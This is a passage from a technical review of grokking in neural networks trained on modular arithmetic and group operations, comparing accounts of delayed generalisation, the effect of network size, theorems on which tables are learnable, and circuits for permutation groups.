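Among solutions that fit equally well, the learner favours the one with the lowest coefficient, increasingly so as n grows. Cullen and colleagues propose that the generalising solution has a lower coefficient than the memorising one. They estimated the coefficient from training data alone in 100 runs of a squaring network with 1,024 hidden units on addition modulo 53. The average estimate rose to a peak and then fell as held-out accuracy increased, which fits the proposal.

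Their formulas fit it less well. For N hidden units, they place the memorising coefficient between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pN, and give ½N(3p − 1) as a reference value for the generalising one. With p = 53 and N = 1,024, the memorising coefficient is between about 2,800 and 27,100 and the generalising one is about 80,900, when the generalising one should be lower. The two values don't measure the same thing, however, because the memorising formula assumes a frozen hidden layer and counts only output weights. The generalising value could also be much lower if many units duplicate one another, as the paper acknowledges, but it would drop below 27,100 only if fewer than about 344 of the 1,024 units were effectively distinct.

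Even a correct ranking of the solutions would not explain the delay, because the formula used to rank them includes the number of examples but not the number of training steps. Cullen and colleagues attribute the timing to the optimiser. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the theory predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects.

The accounts differ most clearly when an experimenter removes weight decay or batch noise:

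| Account | Whole training set at each step, no weight decay | Larger batches, same weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Norm descent | no movement once the loss is zero | similar number of steps |
| Noise-driven escape | no escape | exponentially longer wait |
| Growth of the margin relative to the norm | slow generalisation, unless rounding stops it | similar number of steps |
| Singular learning theory | no prediction of timing | no prediction of timing |

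Results for the middle column already exist. Networks trained with StableMax or ⊥Grad generalise there, so neither a falling norm nor noise is necessary. With ordinary weight decay, norm descent is still the best-supported description of the slow stage, because Musat's simulation isolates it and the delay grows roughly as 1/λ. The last column is the easiest remaining one to test, since it would need only a sweep over batch sizes with the step size and weight decay held fixed.

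## Does a larger network memorise more readily?

A network too small to store its whole training set would have to compute the operation to fit every entry, while a larger one could memorise the entries first and generalise later. Experiments support this general trend, but delayed generalisation can begin at a size much larger than the minimum needed to store the training set.

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, first showed that increasing a network's size can act like training it for longer. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on division modulo 97. As width increased, the held-out loss fell, rose steeply near the width at which the networks could fit their training set, and then fell again. The loss followed the same course during a single long run. They explained both curves by patterns that networks learn at different speeds,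 with the slowest generalising best. One pattern that networks learn quickly, that 0 divided by anything is 0, also generalises, and it briefly lifts held-out accuracy above chance before the network memorises.

In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that extra size helped networks both memorise and generalise. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. Networks with a hidden size of 64 generalised almost perfectly from 3,000 examples, whereas those with a hidden size of 32 needed 4,000. The larger networks also memorised more examples when the labels were random.

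In Huang and colleagues' framework, a network too small to store its training set memorises part of it and then generalises, which also raises its training accuracy. A network large enough to store the whole set memorises all of it first, then generalises if it has enough data. Having more to memorise can also delay generalisation. When Huang and colleagues added a pure memorisation task to the training, held-out accuracy on the algorithmic task stayed near zero until the network was about 1,570 times larger than the algorithmic task alone required.

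### Room to memorise, but no delay

Song and Ye tested where the delay begins. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head on half of the division table, for each of the ten primes from 97 to 139. They varied the width d, the length of the list of numbers that represents each symbol, between 10 and 1,000 across their experiments. A network of width d has

32d² + (2p + 9)d

parameters. Each size had ten runs on each prime, with different random starts and a limit of 5,000 epochs. The delay is the number of epochs between 99% training accuracy and 98% held-out accuracy, or zero if held-out accuracy gets there first. Song and Ye call a size consistently delayed only if all ten runs have a delay.

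The smallest networks underfitted, with low accuracy on training and held-out entries alike. Somewhat larger networks generalised immediately, and still larger ones memorised first.

Many networks that generalised immediately had more than enough parameters to memorise the training answers. At p = 107, the estimate of 0.785 bits per parameter implies that about 49,000 parameters can store them. A network of width 62 has about 137,000 parameters, nearly three times as many, yet at least one of the ten runs at that width generalised without a delay. At width 64, every run had a delay of at least one epoch.

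### Comparing two learning times

Song and Ye propose that what matters is which solution a network learns faster. They measured memorisation time as the number of epochs a network took to reach 99% training accuracy on random labels. The random dataset had as many examples as the division training set, and therefore the same number of bits to store. They measured generalisation time as the number of epochs a network took to reach 99% held-out accuracy on division.

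Both times fall as networks grow, but the memorisation time falls faster. For a network with P parameters, the fitted formulas are

T_gen = 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

T_mem = 2.94 × e^(15.5 f),

where f is the share of the network's estimated capacity that the training answers would fill. At p = 113, they give:

| Parameters | 125,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 | 250,000 | 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
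| Epochs to memorise | 2,760 | 880 | 210 | 90 | 51 |
| Epochs to generalise | 210 | 170 | 124 | 96 | 79 |

Doubling the network from 125,000 to 250,000 parameters divides the generalisation time by about 2 and the memorisation time by about 30. The two times are equal near 240,000 parameters, more than four times the 55,000 needed for storage alone.

Song and Ye suggest that memorising slows exponentially because training examples interfere with one another. Suppose that keeping each of n stored examples intact removes a fraction c/P of the squared length of any update. After n examples, the remaining share is

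(1 − c/P)^n ≈ e^(−nc/P),

so learning takes about e^(nc/P) times as long. If c is one less than the number of symbols, the exponent's coefficient should be between 11.6 and 15.4 for these primes. This is close to the fitted 15.5, or to 11.1 from a fit over a wider range of sizes. But they chose this value of c after seeing the data, and they have no comparable derivation of the generalisation formula.

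### How well does the crossing predict the delay?

For each prime, Song and Ye compared the smallest network size at which a delay consistently appeared with the size at which the two measured curves crossed. The ten primes fell in almost the same order by either size, with a Spearman correlation of 0.988 (1 would mean exactly the same order). However, delays typically began at a size about 32% below the crossing.

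The correlation alone is weak evidence, because both sizes grow with the prime. The storage estimate does too, so it would also rank the primes well. Comparisons between statistical models are more informative. Adding the crossing improved a model that already included the prime, and also one that included the storage estimate instead. Adding the prime to a model based on the crossing made no detectable difference. However, there were only ten primes, and these tests evaluated the models on the same data used to fit them.

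The two measurements are also not independent, because the generalisation time and the delay come from the same held-out accuracy curve. The generalisation time does not isolate generalising either, since the network may be memorising at the same time. In one run at p = 113, the waves that the finished network relied on had reached, by epoch 40, twice the share of the strength they would have if it were spread evenly across all waves. Training accuracy reached 99% at epoch 55 and held-out accuracy did so at epoch 95, so memorising and generalising overlapped.

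Part of the immediate generalisation may come from how Song and Ye measured accuracy. They recorded training accuracy during each epoch with dropout on, but held-out accuracy after the epoch with dropout off. On random labels, measuring training accuracy after the epoch with dropout off cut the measured memorisation time by a factor of 2 to 14, with the largest change in narrow networks. The original method therefore makes narrow networks seem slower to memorise than they are.

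The delays near the boundary are also very short. At p = 107 and width 66, the shortest of the ten delays was 2 epochs, or 24 training steps, compared with close to a million steps in Power and colleagues' division run.

The relationship between crossing and delay also held across primes for addition and multiplication. For division, it held with training fractions of 0.3 and 0.4, a weight decay of 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.0003, although other values of these settings often left too few primes to compare. The gap between the two sizes varied, so the method needs recalibrating for each task. On addition, delays began at a size about 59% below the crossing. Only the tests of depth and starting-weight scale were inconclusive overall, because Song and Ye could locate both sizes in only 2 of 25 combinations of prime and depth and 5 of 15 combinations of prime and starting-weight scale.

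### Tables too large to memorise first

Increasing p enlarges the training set, which slows memorising. According to the fitted formulas, it also reduces the number of epochs needed to generalise, partly because each epoch contains more examples. Delays should therefore become rarer at larger primes. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports a similar trend in one-layer transformers, where the mean delay fell from 2,086 steps at p = 53 to 585 at p = 127.

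Song and Ye's formulas imply that consistent delays disappear at every network size once the prime p is large enough. In very large networks, the memorisation time levels off near 3 epochs while the generalisation time keeps falling, so memorising has its greatest relative advantage at an intermediate size. At p = 113, this size is about 770,000 parameters, where memorising takes about 0.32 times as long as generalising. This minimum ratio rises to about 0.59 at p = 139 and reaches 1 near p = 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), beyond which the formulas predict that generalising is faster at every size.

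Experiments at larger primes agreed only roughly. Sizes with a delay in every run became rarer, and none of those tested at p = 193, 197 or 199 had one. But five exceptions occurred beyond p = 168, three at p = 173 and one each at 181 and 191. The result also depends on requiring a delay in every run. At p = 197 and width 316, eight of the ten runs had a delay of one or two epochs.

In a direct test, Song and Ye measured both times at six primes from 173 to 197. The curves crossed at all six, although the formulas predict no crossing there. The predicted turning point also lies outside the range of capacity shares they used for fitting. The evidence therefore supports a gradual decline in delays better than a sharp end at p = 168.

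Training on a smaller fraction of the table gives the network fewer answers to store, so it should bring the delays back. At p = 197, consistent delays began at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the table, about 210,000 with 30%, and about 110,000 with 25%. Each size was run five times.

### When extra size shortens the delay

In other experiments, a larger network has a shorter delay. Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, trained two-layer ReLU networks on modular addition and forced the inputs through a narrow linear layer before the hidden units:

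| Width of the narrow layer | Result | Median delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | cannot fit the training entries | – |
| 4 or 8 | memorises, no generalisation within 50,000 steps | – |
| 16 | generalises late | 15,000 |
| 32 | generalises late | 7,250 |
| 64 | generalises late | 5,500 |
| 128 | generalises late | 5,250 |

Kam and colleagues present this as the same trend that Song and Ye found, but in Song and Ye's transformers small size removed the delay. The two experiments restrict different things. A narrow layer limits how many frequencies can reach the hidden units, because each frequency needs a cosine and a sine. A layer of width 4 has room for only two frequencies, which leaves a small margin, but the much wider layer after it can still help to store answers. Narrowing a whole transformer also reduces its capacity to store answers.

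*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* found that size had only a weak effect in networks with two hidden layers. Doubling the width reduced the number of steps before generalisation by a factor of about 1.2. The time falls roughly as P^(−0.17), where P is the number of parameters, compared with P^(−1.11) for Song and Ye's transformers. This estimate comes from only three widths. Each step also takes about four times as much computation at double the width, so the wider network needs about 3.3 times as much computation in total to generalise.

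Outside modular arithmetic, *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports that a transformer with about 1,460 parameters answered held-out sums and differences of small numbers correctly, while larger transformers failed on all of them. But the test had only four expressions, all combinations of 5 and 7, so it is weak evidence of a general effect.

### A network that cannot memorise at any width

Kam and colleagues also studied a network in which extra width adds no capacity beyond a few hidden units. It represents the number n by its point on the circle, written as the complex number ω^n, where ω = e^(2πi/p). Multiplying two such numbers adds their angles. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the two inputs and raises it to a fixed power k. For k = 2, a unit with weights u and v computes

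(uω^a + vω^b)² = u² ω^(2a) + 2uv ω^(a+b) + v² ω^(2b).

Every unit produces the same three waves, and extra units only change how much of each wave the output contains. The network can therefore compute 2a, a + b or 2b, but not a + 2b. In general, for small non-negative m and n, it can compute ma + nb only if m + n = k.

At p = 97, a network with 5,000 hidden units has 15,000 complex weights, which is more than the number of entries in the table. For k = 2, it still has only three effective coefficients, so it cannot store the training entries for a + 2b. Kam and colleagues proved that, with high probability over the choice of training entries, the training loss on such a task has a positive lower bound that does not depend on width.

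The experiments covered 39 tasks with five values of k and three runs each, training on 40% of the table modulo 97. No run memorised without generalising. All 510 runs expected to fail failed even on the training entries. Of the 75 runs expected to succeed, 74 did, with almost no gap between training and held-out accuracy, and the other succeeded with longer training and a limit on gradient size.

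An ordinary ReLU network memorised all 39 tasks and generalised late on some of them. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden units, because the ReLU network also had one-hot inputs, a different loss and much stronger weight decay.

The choice of inputs matters. When Kam and colleagues let the network learn its own complex number for each input, it solved 38 of the 39 tasks at every k. Only multiplication, ab, remained impossible, because the table of values ω^(ab) has rank p, while the network's output has rank at most k + 1. Most runs with learned inputs still showed no delay.

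Even this failure depends on the hidden units and the fixed code for the answers together, not on multiplication alone. Apart from zero, multiplication is addition with the numbers renamed. If the code for the answers followed the renamed order, the table would have rank 1 and the network could represent it.

### Depth, architecture and activation function

Comparisons between architectures are hard to interpret because each network responds differently to weight decay. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* illustrates this difficulty using addition modulo 97. Four of five two-layer networks generalised, but none of five four-layer networks did within 400,000 steps. Three of five eight-layer networks generalised, helped by greater width, normalisation and residual connections, which add each block's input to its output.

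Excessive weight decay explains the failure of the plain four-layer networks better than depth does. These networks used a weight decay of 0.002, and at that strength wider four-layer networks could not even fit the training entries within 60,000 steps. When weight decay was 0.001, all three wider networks generalised, after an average delay of about 25,000 steps.

The same study compared one-layer transformers with four-layer networks without attention, using five runs of each. The average delay was initially 50,800 steps for the transformers and 45,600 for the other networks, a ratio of 1.11. After weight decay was tuned for each architecture, the ratio rose to 1.90 because the other networks' average fell to 26,800 steps. The study attributes the increase to a poor initial setting for the transformers, but their average did not change. The transformers' delays also varied so much, with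 a standard deviation of 38,745 steps, that five runs are too few to establish a reliable difference.

The activation function had a larger effect, but this effect also depended on the other settings. In four-layer networks of width 512 with a weight decay of 0.0005, GELU units generalised after an average delay of 45,600 steps and ReLU units after 196,800. On multiplication, GELU was faster by a similar factor, 3.8. But in the networks of width 256 with a weight decay of 0.002, no GELU run generalised, while two of five ReLU runs did.

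## For which tables do the seen entries lead training to the unseen ones?

In almost all of the p^(p²) possible p × p tables, nothing links the seen entries to the unseen ones, so no learner can reliably beat guessing. Gu and colleagues calculate how unlikely a lucky success is when every entry is an independent random symbol. For q symbols and T unseen entries, the chance that a learner gets at least a share τ of them right (for τ above 1/q) is at most

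exp(−2 (τ − 1/q)² T).

With 97 symbols and 30% of the table visible, the chance of getting even 5% of the other entries right is below one in a billion.

Networks also fail to generalise on some tables that have a short formula. Gromov reports that fully connected networks, like Power and colleagues' transformer, never generalise on x³ + xy² + y, even when trained on more than 90% of the table.

### Formulas that hide a sum

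Gromov's wave weights work for n² + m² and, in the same way, for any formula of the form f(n) + g(m). They also work for F(f(n) + g(m)) if the function F is invertible. The output wave for an answer q then uses F⁻¹(q), the number that F maps to q.

Squaring cannot be undone uniquely, because r and −r have the same square. For (n + m)², Gromov's formula for the weights uses only one of the two roots and gets about half the table right. If the formula instead adds the output waves for both roots, the same network gives the right answer the highest logit for every entry.

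Formulas that mix addition and multiplication in other ways are much harder to learn. Gromov found that networks need more data and time to learn them and do not always reach 100% accuracy, and he saw no way to predict which ones a network will learn. Gu and colleagues did nine training runs on each of nine polynomial rules. The delayed jump appeared in every run for six of the rules and in no run for the other three, which have cross terms (products of the two inputs).

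A cross term alone does not make a table hard. The formula n² + 2nm + m² has one, but it equals (n + m)², so it fits the form F(f(n) + g(m)). The formula n² + nm + m² cannot be written in that form. Zihan Gu, Ruoyu Chen and others (2025) found that a two-layer network stalled near 1% accuracy on it, while a transformer partially generalised.

### Shuffled addition

The length of a formula is a poor guide to difficulty, because it depends on how the symbols are named. Renaming the rows, columns and answers of an addition table makes no difference to a network with one-hot inputs, but it can change the formula completely. Every table modulo a prime can be written as a polynomial. For addition modulo 97 the polynomial is x + y, but after one such renaming it has 9,118 of the 9,409 possible terms and a total degree of 190.

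Gu and colleagues trained networks on 30% of the entries in each of ten shuffled addition tables, with three random starts per table. All 30 runs memorised and then generalised, reaching a final held-out accuracy between 96.9% and 100%, with a median of 100%. The jump to generalisation came between 13,000 and 21,000 steps, and about 93% of the variation in its timing came from the random start rather than the shuffle.

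The random Latin squares on which networks scored below chance are a good comparison for shuffled addition, because they have about as many polynomial terms and the same degree. Gu and colleagues made these eight tables by placing each symbol according to a random matching of rows with columns. None of the 24 runs on them ended above 0.14% accuracy.

The number of waves in a table is just as misleading. Kam and colleagues write the answer f(a, b) as a point on the circle, ω^f(a, b). For a + b, this function is a single wave in a and b, whereas for a² + b² it contains waves across the whole range of frequencies. Yet Gromov's network computes both operations in the same way.

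Renamed addition tables are still a tiny fraction of all Latin squares, except at very small sizes. With 5 symbols, they are 17,280 of the 161,280 Latin squares, more than one in ten. With 97 symbols, there are fewer than 10^456 renamed addition tables and more than 10^10,000 Latin squares.

### All, some or none

A training run that generalises shows that one solution does. It does not show that training was bound to find such a solution. Gu and colleagues therefore consider every minimum-norm solution, that is, every network with the smallest parameter norm among those that give each training entry a margin of at least 1. For a chosen accuracy, say 90%, there are three possibilities:

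- **All-good:** every minimum-norm solution reaches 90% on the unseen entries.
- **Mixed:** some reach it and others do not.
- **No-good:** none reaches it.

Which case a table falls into can depend on which entries the experimenter happens to show, so each table has a probability of falling into each case. Renaming the symbols does not change these probabilities, because it only reorders the weights and leaves their norm unchanged.

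Their main positive theorem covers every finite abelian group. A group is a set with an associative operation that has a neutral element and can always be undone, and it is abelian if the order of the two inputs doesn't matter. Examples include addition modulo q and adding pairs of numbers place by place. For any fixed training fraction, the accuracy of even the worst minimum-norm solution approaches 100% as the table grows, with probability approaching 1.

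By contrast, when a learner sees a fixed fraction of a Latin square drawn uniformly at random, the probability that it reaches any fixed positive accuracy on the unseen entries approaches zero as the square grows. This applies to every method that sees only the training entries, including any rule for choosing among the minimum-norm solutions.

### Why cheap networks must get addition right

The proof for addition begins with a wave network that computes the whole table. The network needs enough frequencies to keep their average cosine below about 0.42 at every wrong answer. Sixty frequencies chosen at random, with repeats allowed, can achieve this at q = 97, and 167 are enough near q = 1,000,000.

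The network must also multiply waves with ReLU units, which it does with the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4.

A few straight segments approximate each square, so the product is off by at most 1/36. Each bend between segments takes one or two ReLU units that add a value for the row to a value for the column, as the first layer does. In the finished network, the right answer's logit exceeds every other logit by between 1 and 9.

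Gu and colleagues measure the size of a network's weights by the product of norms used earlier to distinguish lookup weights from wave weights. For the wave network, this product is at most about q√(log q). The wave network satisfies all the conditions on the training entries, so the product for a minimum-norm solution cannot be larger.

Now suppose that some minimum-norm solution F gets many unseen entries wrong. Its errors might be tiny, with a wrong answer ahead by a hair, which would make them hard to count. The proof enlarges them by subtracting the wave network's logits W:

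D = 9F − W.

On a training entry, the right answer leads by at least 1 in F and by at most 9 in W, so it does not fall behind in D. If a wrong answer at an unseen entry leads the right one by 0.01 in F and trails it by 2 in W, then it leads by 9 × 0.01 + 2 = 2.09 in D. Wherever F is wrong, some wrong answer leads by at least 1 in D, and D still has low complexity.

So the proof only has to rule out simple networks that agree with the training entries but are clearly wrong on a fixed share of the table. Any single given network is easy to rule out. If it is clearly wrong on 10% of the 9,409 entries at q = 97, the probability that a random 30% sample includes none of those wrong entries is below 10^−145.

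But training chooses the network after seeing the sample, so the proof must cover all networks with small weight norm at once. Before the sample is drawn, Gu and colleagues list the sets of entries on which such networks can be clearly wrong. The list is short because these networks can be simplified. Their first layer is close to a matrix of rank about √q, and a limited number of their hidden units can stand in for the rest with little error. The simplified network has few parameters, so its units can switch on and off in relatively few patterns across the table.

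Up to a constant factor, the logarithm of the number of sets is at most q^(3/2) (log q)³. The probability of missing one large set falls like e^(−cq²), where c is a positive constant. For large q, this probability shrinks much faster than the number of sets grows, so the sample almost certainly rules out every bad candidate. The proof uses addition only in the wave network. Other abelian groups have their own versions of waves, which require the same resources, so the rest of the proof applies to them unchanged.

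### Why random Latin squares defeat every learner

The negative theorem follows from a counting argument. If n = αq² entries are visible, their answers can be filled in at most q^n ways, so a learner can produce at most q^n different completed tables.

A completed table with accuracy τ may disagree with the true square in up to r = (1 − τ)(1 − α)q² places. At most 2^(q²) × q^r squares are that close to it. There are at least (q/e²)^(q²) Latin squares in total, so the share on which the learner succeeds is at most

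q^n × 2^(q²) × q^r / (q/e²)^(q²) = (2e² / q^(τ(1 − α)))^(q²).

The share falls sharply once q^(τ(1 − α)) exceeds 2e², or about 14.8. With 30% of the entries visible, the bound at q = 97 rules out only accuracies above about 84%, and it rules out 10% accuracy only if q exceeds 5 × 10^16.

The rule about rows and columns was enough to fill in every missing entry of the table modulo 5, but it becomes less useful as tables grow. With 90% of a Latin square visible, the rule fails to exclude about 1% of the wrong answers for an unseen entry. That leaves about one wrong candidate at q = 97 and about 100 at q = 10,000.

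### How far the theorems reach

The positive theorem describes a limit, so it guarantees nothing at q = 97 or any other particular size. The proof for addition suggests that it could work for training fractions well above (log q)³/√q, but this expression exceeds 1 at q = 97 and drops below 0.3 only near q = 1,000,000,000. Trained networks generalise at far smaller sizes. Gu and colleagues measured the smallest training fraction at which all five runs reached exactly 100% within 80,000 steps:

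| Modulus | Training fraction | Training entries |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 33% | 728 |
| 79 | 25% | 1,560 |
| 113 | 23% | 2,936 |
| 211 | 20% | 8,904 |

The fraction falls as the table grows, as expected from the theorem. Between the first and last rows it falls roughly as q^(−1/3), the rate in Mohamadi and colleagues' bound. But the exponents between neighbouring rows range from −0.22 to −0.53, so these four points cannot confirm a rate.

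The theorem also assumes that training ends at a minimum-norm solution, an assumption none of these experiments tested. It does not describe training over time, so it cannot predict the delay. Its proof covers networks with a single hidden layer, with or without biases, but not deeper ones.

It is unknown whether the mixed case ever occurs. For a random Latin square, some minimum-norm solution might generalise by luck, but a learner could not identify which one. The all-good case does not require a low-norm network that computes the whole table. Gu and colleagues constructed a family of Latin squares that is all-good although its networks have norms too large for their original criterion. They conjecture that all-good tables must satisfy a looser limit on the norm, which ignores a vanishing share of entries.

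### Learning part of the answer

Gu and colleagues combined small tables into 64-symbol tables that are partly orderly and partly random. In one of them, each symbol consists of a bit and a number from 0 to 31. The bits add modulo 2, while a random Latin square combines the numbers, so a network can get the bit right and the number wrong.

They trained six runs per table on about 30% of the entries. These are the median accuracies on the unseen ones, where guessing would score 1.6% for the full answer and 50% for the bit:

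| Orderly part | Random part | Full answer | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| addition modulo 2 and modulo 32 | none | 90.9% | 99.8% |
| addition modulo 2 and modulo 4 | 8 symbols | 59.4% | 99.2% |
| addition modulo 2, twice | 16 symbols | 1.7% | 98.2% |
| addition modulo 2 | 32 symbols | 0.3% | 98.2% |
| none | 64 symbols | 0.07% | – |

The scores in the third and fourth rows are low even though the training set contains enough information to work out most of the unseen entries. In the combined tables, each entry of the random part occurs once for every combination of the orderly parts. With 16 random symbols, it occurs 16 times, so for over 99% of unseen entries, the same random-part entry also appears in the training set. With 32 random symbols, this is true for about two-thirds of them. A learner given the split of each symbol into its random and orderly parts could look these answers up, but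 the networks did not find the whole split.

More training data brings out finer parts of the answer. With three bits and a random part of 8 symbols, the median accuracy at three training fractions was:

| Training fraction | One bit | All three bits | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.8% | 39.8% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 88.2% |
| 40% | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |

Accuracy on one chosen bit can be misleadingly low. In a run with two bits, accuracy was 45.6% on the bit that the researchers had picked in advance, but 98.6% on a different combination of the two bits.

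Accuracy on the unseen entries also varied among tables with no random part. It reached 100% in all six runs for adding six separate bits modulo 2, and a median of 94.9% for addition modulo 64. The symmetries of a regular 32-sided polygon form a non-abelian group of 64 elements. All six runs on this group's table made the delayed jump, with a median of 87.0%, although no theorem guarantees this.

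### When the order of the inputs matters

Waves alone cannot represent a non-abelian group, in which ab and ba can differ. For example, swapping the first two of three objects and then the last two gives a different result from doing the swaps in the opposite order. Waves turn the operation into adding angles, which gives the same total in either order.

Matrices can, since their products depend on the order. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a, so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). *A Toy Model of Universality* proposes that networks use such matrices in three steps:

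1. The input weights turn a and b into ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden units compute the product ρ(ab).
3. The logit of c is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹.

For addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), the familiar wave. For S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects, the most useful matrices are 4 × 4 and form the "standard" representation. Their trace is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. The right answer therefore scores 5 − 1 = 4. Two different rearrangements can agree on at most three objects, so every wrong answer scores 2 or less.

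In the main network for S5, this trace and a simpler one that separates even from odd rearrangements accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Deleting the part of the hidden layer that corresponds to the standard ρ(ab) raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55. Networks for seven groups showed matching patterns, but runs that differed only in their random start often used different representations.

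In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on S5 and on the 720 rearrangements of six objects, and disputed the second step. They found no matrix multiplication except in the simple case of even and odd rearrangements. Nearly every hidden unit's input weights took only a few distinct values, and all members of a coset shared the same value. A subgroup divides a group into blocks of equal size called cosets, such as the block of all rearrangements that send object 1 to place 5.

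One of these units tests whether ab (first b, then a) sends object 1 to place 5. This happens if b sends object 1 to the place whose contents a moves to place 5. The unit's weights give the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The unit takes the value of the place whose contents a moves to place 5 and subtracts the value of the place where b sends object 1. The result is zero only if the two places are the same.

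ReLU sets negative results to zero, so a single unit detects only some of the mismatches, and a unit with opposite signs detects the others. This explains why the average loss over 128 networks fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³ when Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value after training. Reversing the sign of both inputs to the hidden units left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to zero.

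### Two accounts of one circuit

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, reconciled the two accounts. In the standard representation of S5, the matrices shuffle five evenly spaced vectors, one for each object. A unit that reads one of these vectors uses entries of the matrices, and its value is also constant on cosets. For the input weights of a single unit, their description is equivalent to the two earlier ones combined. It also specifies how the units fit together, which neither earlier account did.

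With three objects, the circuit is small enough to follow. It has nine hidden units, one for each combination of an object and a place, and all of them use the values 1, 0 and −1 for places 1, 2 and 3. Let b send 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and let a swap 1 and 2. Then ab leaves 1 alone and swaps 2 and 3. The units have these outputs:

| | To place 1 | To place 2 | To place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Object 1** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
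| **Object 2** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Object 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each output is a penalty on all answers that make that move. The right answer sends 1 to 1, 2 to 3 and 3 to 2, and receives no penalty, so its logit is 0. The answer that leaves everything in place receives a total penalty of 2, and the other four receive 1 or 2.

The right answer scores highest for every input. For any candidate answer, the three differences before ReLU add up to zero, because each place's value is added once and subtracted once. For a wrong answer they are not all zero, so at least one is positive and counts as a penalty. With 25 units, the same design gives the right answer for all 14,400 products in S5.

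This also helps to explain which representations networks tend to learn. S5 has a second representation with four rows and columns, but its smallest set of shuffled vectors has 10 members instead of 5, so a complete circuit needs 100 units. Networks learn it less often, even though, according to *A Toy Model of Universality*, it performs better at a given weight norm. Efficiency in the sense of Varma and colleagues therefore does not alone determine which representation a network learns.

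Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by the accuracy it could guarantee. Their program uses the explanation to build an idealised version of a trained network, then calculates how far the real logits could differ from the ideal ones. The ideal logits depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so checking them for one input is enough for every input. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on S5, and the check took about a third of the time needed to try every input. An explanation based on cosets alone could not guarantee any accuracy above 0% for any of the networks.

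The new account also gave no guarantee for roughly half of the networks. In many of these, the units used inconsistent values for the places, or some of the 25 combinations were missing. So even for a group of 120 elements, researchers can fully explain only about half of the networks that solve the task.

The matrices also make it hard to extend the theorem on abelian groups. Gu and colleagues point out that a direct construction with d × d matrices needs d³ products for each representation, and that the errors in these products add up. The symmetries of polygons are the natural next case because they need matrices no larger than 2 × 2.

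### Symmetry in the task and in the sample

Wu and colleagues' ideal logits have a symmetry: multiplying the input a and the answer c on the left by the same element leaves a⁻¹cb⁻¹, and therefore the logit, unchanged. For modular addition, this means that adding 1 to both an input and the answer doesn't change the logit. Once a network has such a symmetry, one training entry helps determine its answers for many unseen entries.

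Hwang and Park's *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) attributes generalisation to symmetry in the task. In 20 runs per task, the researchers measured how strongly the network violated that symmetry. Runs whose violation fell below a certain level went on to reach perfect held-out accuracy and the others did not, though the boundary was not completely sharp.

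Part of this is unavoidable, because a network that answers every entry correctly must respect the symmetry, at least in its answers. The order of events is more informative. Hwang and Park report that networks first memorise, then acquire the symmetry and generalise, and only then arrange their embeddings in a simple geometric shape. Swaroop, however, recovered waves from ReLU networks that were still memorising. Those networks had no separate embeddings, so the two results may concern different parts of the computation.

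Symmetry in the training set has the opposite effect. Tomàs Bernal, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, found that recursive feature machines generalise on algebraic tasks only when a certain symmetry in the training set is broken. For example, if the training set contains no entry from row 3 or row 4, exchanging the two rows leaves it unchanged, so a method that treats all symbols alike cannot distinguish them.

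A training set can be designed to leave out whole rows of the table, which a random sample rarely does. Gu, Chen and others trained transformers on 30% of the addition table modulo 97, excluding all entries whose first number was at or below a cutoff. Final accuracy was 89.9% with a cutoff of 40 and 7.6% with a cutoff of 67. A transformer can still learn about a missing first number from entries where it comes second, which may be why accuracy stayed high with the lower cutoff. When they instead excluded a square block, where both numbers were at most 60, accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 100% for a random sample of the same size.
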